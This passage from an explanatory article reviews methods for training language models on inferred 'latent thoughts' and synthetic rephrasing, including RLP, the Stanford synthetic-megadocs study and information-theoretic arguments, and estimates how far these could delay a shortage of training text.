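The loop also still depends on a teacher for its warmstart data. That data was only 3% of all the raw text in the second experiment, but Ruan and colleagues didn't test the loop without it in either experiment. A more capable model could perhaps write its own first thoughts when prompted. They list the choice of warmstart data among the design questions they didn't explore.

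### Rewarding thoughts that improve prediction

A method from NVIDIA dispenses with the teacher's thoughts and uses reinforcement learning instead. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward a model for thoughts that help it predict the next token of an ordinary document. They presented *RLP* at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The reward for a thought c before the token x is

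r = log p(x | context, c) − log p̄(x | context),

where p̄ is the prediction of a slightly older version of the model without a thought. If a thought raises the probability of the correct token from 10% to 40%, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. If it lowers the probability to 5%, the reward is −0.69. The older version is a running average that moves 0.1% of the way towards the current model at each training step. A frozen version would soon be too easy to beat, while one that kept up exactly could push the rewards towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

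This reward is closely related to BoLT's weight. As in Quiet-STaR, a model in RLP writes its thought before seeing the next token, so it can't copy the answer into the thought. In BoLT's notation, this means q(Z | X) is equal to p(Z). The two cancel in the weight, leaving p(X | Z), and the logarithm of p(X | Z) is the first term of the reward.

In the main experiments, the model writes 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each at one random point in each document. Training makes thoughts with above-average reward for the group more likely and the others less likely. It updates the model only through the thought tokens, with no ordinary next-token training on the document. This takes a lot of compute, because the model may write nearly 33,000 tokens to learn from predicting a single token.

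Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to Qwen3-1.7B-Base with 1 billion tokens of pretraining text and compared it with ordinary continued pretraining on the same text. They also tested a 12-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. They gave 250 million tokens of RLP to a version that had trained on 19.8 trillion tokens, and compared it with a version that continued ordinary training to 20 trillion tokens. The table gives average scores before and after the same final tuning.

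| Model and training | Mathematics | Science | Mathematics, tuned | Science, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no further pretraining | 29.2 | 34.5 | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Qwen, continued pretraining | 36.9 | 32.0 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Qwen, RLP | 38.1 | 39.7 | 43.2 | 45.7 |
| Nemotron, ordinary pretraining | 61.4 | 34.5 | 70.2 | 58.9 |
| Nemotron, RLP | 65.3 | 57.3 | 74.9 | 64.5 |

Qwen's mathematics averages are higher here than in the paper because the paper divides the sum of five test scores by six. Before the final tuning, RLP beat continued pretraining by only 1.2 points in mathematics. Its lead in science was larger, partly because continued pretraining lowered the science scores.

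RLP uses much more compute than ordinary training on the same text because the model writes so much. In a separate test, Hatamizadeh and colleagues gave Qwen either 170 million tokens of RLP or 6 billion tokens of ordinary training, which took about the same computation. Both used a collection of mathematical and general reasoning problems. The overall average rose from 34.2% to 43.4% with RLP and to 38.0% with ordinary training, so RLP's advantage doesn't come simply from using more compute.

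RLP seems to improve a model's use of what it already knows more than it adds new knowledge. Nemotron's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 54.1% to 78.8%, but 250 million tokens could hardly have added that much knowledge to a model already trained on 19.8 trillion. The comparison model reached 73.6% with the final tuning alone. Both of NVIDIA's starting models were also much stronger than TinyLlama, and Qwen could already solve 54.2% of the GSM8K problems. RLP shows that capable models can improve by training on their own thoughts without a teacher's examples, but it is weaker evidence than BoLT that such thoughts help a model learn more from a limited corpus.

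## How far inferred thoughts can stretch a limited supply of text

BoLT and RLP raise test scores, but neither experiment shows how much extra human text would have produced the same gains. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, which a Stanford team that included Hashimoto released in March 2026, gives an estimate. The team took 164,000 general web documents, about 200 million tokens, and looked for the best 300-million-parameter model they could train on them without limiting computing power.

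### What 32 thoughts per document are worth

The team compared three kinds of synthetic text written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In simple rephrasing, the generator rewrites a document as a Wikipedia-style article up to 32 times, and each version becomes a separate training document. Stitched rephrasing joins all the versions into one long "megadoc", with the original at the end. For latent thoughts, the team split each document into up to 33 equal chunks and had the generator write a thought for every gap between them. They used Ruan and colleagues' prompt but showed the generator the whole document instead of only a chunk and the three before it.

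The team tuned the number of passes, the weight decay and the learning rate for each method and for training on raw text alone. They then measured the loss on unseen web documents with no synthetic text. The table gives the results for 32 generations per document. The benchmark gain is the rise in average accuracy on three tests of science and everyday physical reasoning.

| Method | Equivalent amount of raw text | Benchmark gain |
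|---|---|---|
| Simple rephrasing | 1.48 times | 5 points |
| Stitched rephrasing | 1.64 times | 6 points |
| Latent thoughts | 1.80 times | 9 points |

The raw-text model reached a loss of 3.55, compared with 3.41 for simple rephrasing and about 3.34 for latent thoughts. To convert these losses into amounts of text, the team used a curve from their earlier work on raw-text training:

L(D) = 1.89 + 1.30 / D^0.23

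Here D is the amount of raw text, and 1.89 is the loss that would remain with an unlimited supply. Solving for D at two different losses and dividing gives

D₂ / D₁ = ((L₁ − 1.89) / (L₂ − 1.89))^(1/0.23).

For latent thoughts, the multiple is (1.66 / 1.45)^4.35, or 1.80. The curve is so flat that a 6% reduction in loss counts as 80% more text. The multiples therefore depend heavily on the fitted curve, and they don't come from direct comparisons with models trained on more text.

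The advantage of megadocs over simple rephrasing grew from 0.02 in loss with four generations per document to 0.07 with 32. Much of this growth came from longer training. The best run with latent thoughts made 32 passes over the original documents, compared with 16 for simple rephrasing, and took five times as many training steps before overfitting. With the settings that suited simple rephrasing, megadocs still helped, but their advantage stopped growing. So the thoughts help partly by letting a model reread a small corpus more often.

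The Stanford team reports that latent thoughts brought no such improvement in the original study. But Ruan and colleagues caution that loss on raw text is a poor measure for their models, which train on text with thoughts but can't use them in that test. The Stanford team avoided this mismatch by also training on a separate stream of unaltered documents. In a small test with stitched rephrasing, that stream accounted for 70% of the improvement in loss, so it may explain why the two studies disagree.

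### Three measures of data efficiency

Studies of latent thoughts measure "data efficiency" in three ways. Ruan and colleagues fix the amount of raw text and compare test scores. Microsoft's *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* counts the training tokens, including thoughts, that a model needs to reach a given score, and reports a threefold reduction. The Stanford team estimates how much raw text would give the same loss.

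Latent thoughts stretched the raw text 1.8-fold but used at least ten times as many training tokens as the raw-text model, which would be a disadvantage by Microsoft's measure. In Stanford's best run with latent thoughts, the unaltered documents made up a tenth of the training tokens, so 32 passes over 200 million tokens of them meant training on about 64 billion tokens in all. The raw-text model made at most 32 passes, or 6.4 billion tokens.

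Test scores don't convert into amounts of text either. On MATH, Ruan and colleagues' model beat one trained on 17 times as much unique text. The same method would have a multiple of at most 1 on the Stanford measure, because loss didn't improve, although the MATH result might suggest a multiple of more than 17. Thoughts from GPT-4o-mini improved the model's problem solving but not its prediction of web pages.

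The Stanford measure is the most relevant of the three to the question of a data wall, because it assumes that text is scarce and computing power is plentiful. It also gives the least favorable result.

### Whether the gain comes from the teacher

Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as much text as the Stanford team's student models had. The latent thoughts it generates may simply pass on some of what it learned from that text, which wouldn't help a developer that has no stronger model to learn from. The Stanford team worries about this more with latent thoughts than with rephrasing, presumably because explaining a passage takes more outside knowledge than restating it.

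To test whether the benefit depended on the teacher being much more capable than the student, they trained students five times larger, with 1.5 billion parameters, on the same documents and synthetic text. If it did, the benefit should have shrunk, but the improvement in loss grew by at least 0.06 for all three methods. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the larger students had still trained on only 200 million tokens of human text. They could benefit as much from the teacher's knowledge as the smaller ones, and they had more capacity to absorb it.

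A better test trains a model on text it generated itself. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* describes one by Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto, in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained on 1.3 million tokens of articles and then answered questions about them. Training repeatedly on the articles raised its accuracy by at most 3.5 points, while training on 840 million tokens of its own rephrases raised it by 16.6 points. No stronger model was involved, so the gain must have come from the extra processing. That processing was extensive, at about 650 tokens of rephrasing for every token of the articles.

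The same experiments suggest that a generator needs to be competent but not exceptional. Rephrases from a 1-billion-parameter model didn't help and sometimes did harm, while those from a 70-billion-parameter model were hardly better than those from the 8-billion-parameter one. If the generator helped mainly by passing on its knowledge, larger generators should have helped more.

All of this concerns rephrasing. For latent thoughts, the evidence of self-improvement comes from BoLT and RLP, and neither study estimates how much raw text would produce the same gain. The Stanford team couldn't test the 1.80 figure without a stronger generator, because a model trained on 200 million tokens can't follow instructions reliably enough to write the thoughts.

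### Whether a model can add information to its own training text

A more theoretical objection would hold even if no teacher were involved. According to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can't add information about the source of the data. Let X be the source, D the corpus and Z anything that a model computes from the corpus alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D),

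where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Thoughts that a model infers from its own corpus belong to Z. Sampling them at random makes them more varied, but randomness carries no information about X.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) concludes that synthetic data works only if some outside signal enters the process, such as a program that checks answers or an environment the model can act in. BoLT gets such a signal from its warmstart, but the model kept improving through later iterations on a fixed corpus without any outside signal.

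The inequality assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this is why it seems to conflict with practice. Such a learner would already know everything that follows from its data, so spelling out the implications couldn't help it. A real model has to work them out or be shown them. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess from the rules and games against itself. Because the rules and the training algorithm are short, classical information theory implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, even though its weights hold megabytes of strategy.

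To measure what a limited learner can gain, Finzi and colleagues define "epiplexity". Among all programs P that run within a given time limit, they take the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

In this formula, X is the data, |P| is the length of the program, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. Epiplexity is the length of the selected program, which represents the structure the learner can extract. The second term represents what still looks random to the learner. For a neural network, a rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the loss curve during training and the final loss.

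One experiment used cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule. A language model received the starting state of 64 cells and had to predict their state 48 steps later. Under one rule, it learned the pattern almost at once. Under another, the result looked random and the model made no progress. Under a third, its loss kept falling slowly as it learned more of the structure. All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run. Computation can therefore create something worth learning, but using more of it to infer thoughts doesn't guarantee that they will be useful.

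In another of their experiments, which is closer to the problem of unstated reasoning, the model had to predict the outcome with some of the starting cells hidden. With h cells hidden there are 2^h possible starting states, and the compute needed for training grew exponentially with h. By analogy, a thought that supplies a missing step could save a model a long search. But epiplexity rose when the model had to infer the hidden cells, which suggests that a thought that supplies too much can leave the model with less to learn. Ruan and colleagues' format keeps some of that inference, because about half the time the model has to produce the thought from the passage.

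*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* also gives direct evidence that models leave much of their training text unused. Letting models retrieve passages from pretraining datasets while answering MMLU questions helped about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining compute. The inequality still rules out learning a fact that the corpus neither states nor implies, but models are evidently far from that limit. Experiments are needed to find out how much of the gap latent thoughts can close. Measuring epiplexity isn't enough because, as Finzi and colleagues point out, a model may extract a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a particular task.

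### How much time the gain would buy

A rough calculation shows what the Stanford multiples would mean for the date when text runs out. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, which is within the range of 4 to 6 that Epoch AI gives for frontier language models. If the text needed grows as the square root of compute, demand rises 2.12-fold a year. A method that makes each token worth m tokens then delays the shortage by

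t = ln m / ln 2.12 years.

Actual training sets have grown faster than this, which shortens the delay. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, puts their growth at 2.7-fold a year.

| Method | Multiple | Delay at 2.12-fold growth | Delay at 2.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rephrasing | 1.48 | 6 months | 5 months |
| Stitched rephrasing | 1.64 | 8 months | 6 months |
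| Latent thoughts | 1.80 | 9 months | 7 months |

Each delay happens only once. To delay the shortage by three years at the slower rate of growth, a method would need to make the text go about 9.5 times as far.

The biggest assumption is that the multiples hold at frontier scale. By 2024, the largest training sets contained tens of thousands of times as much text as the Stanford experiment, and nobody knows whether the benefit grows or shrinks over that range. The larger students gained more, which is encouraging, but a frontier model may already infer much of what the thoughts would add. The multiples account for repeated passes, because the raw-text baseline also made them, so subtracting the value of repetition again would double-count it.

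Writing the thoughts would also take a lot of computation. In the Stanford experiment, an average document had 1,243 tokens and an average thought had 424, so 32 thoughts added about 11 tokens for every original token. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens would need about 109 trillion tokens of thoughts. Epoch AI says that OpenAI was generating around 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024. At that rate, the job would take about three years. Capacity has grown since then, and a fairly small generator might be good enough, but the developer would also have to train on a corpus about twelve times as long. Using fewer thoughts would reduce both the computation and the benefit.

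The calculation also assumes that developers now train on raw text alone, but many don't. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* lists Moonshot's Kimi K2, the open model Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset as releases that use synthetic data, and says rephrasing is the most common kind. The leading American companies disclose less. Epoch AI reports a widespread belief that the newest frontier models of 2025 relied heavily on synthetic data, and Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* mentions guesses that companies spend about 20% of their compute on generating data. This evidence doesn't show that any of these developers trains on latent thoughts. For a developer that already rephrases its corpus, switching to latent thoughts would make the text worth 1.80 / 1.48, or 1.22 times as much, and extend the supply by only about three months.

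### Positions on the data wall

Concern about running out of training data has eased since 2024. In Fortune (2024), Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers behind Epoch AI's estimate of the text stock, called data "a serious bottleneck" and said that developers who ran short could no longer scale up their models efficiently. By 2025, Epoch AI thought that human-written text might run out before 2030 but that data in general would not. Images, audio and video might expand the stock tenfold or more, if training on them improves valuable abilities. Reasoning training also needs very little human text. By Epoch AI's account, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training generated trillions of tokens from tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems.

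Epoch AI is less sure how much synthetic data can help. A model's output reflects the distribution it has learned, and important abilities may lie outside that distribution. Checking answers or running code can add new information, but inferring thoughts from existing documents includes no such check unless a developer adds one.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limited text is already reducing the returns to larger pretraining runs, and that new techniques such as reinforcement learning have kept overall progress going. It distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage, where coverage means having any data on the relevant skills. Latent thoughts mainly address quantity, by getting more out of existing text. They may also improve quality when they add a clear derivation to a muddled web page. They can do little for coverage,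 because a model can't infer the thinking behind documents that nobody has written.

Much of the current dispute is about whether existing text covers what models need to learn. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that a lack of data would slow any attempt to automate AI research, because much of the necessary skill exists only as people's tacit knowledge or depends on studies that nobody has run. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* likewise argues that neither more efficient learning nor synthetic data can make up for experience that no one has recorded.

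Tom Davidson of Forethought expects AI systems to discover much more efficient ways of learning, since people already learn from far less data, and then to need only modest amounts of real-world experience. Latent thoughts are a small step in that direction, because a 1.8-fold gain is tiny compared with the gap between models and people. Reed's objection would still apply even if the gain were much larger.
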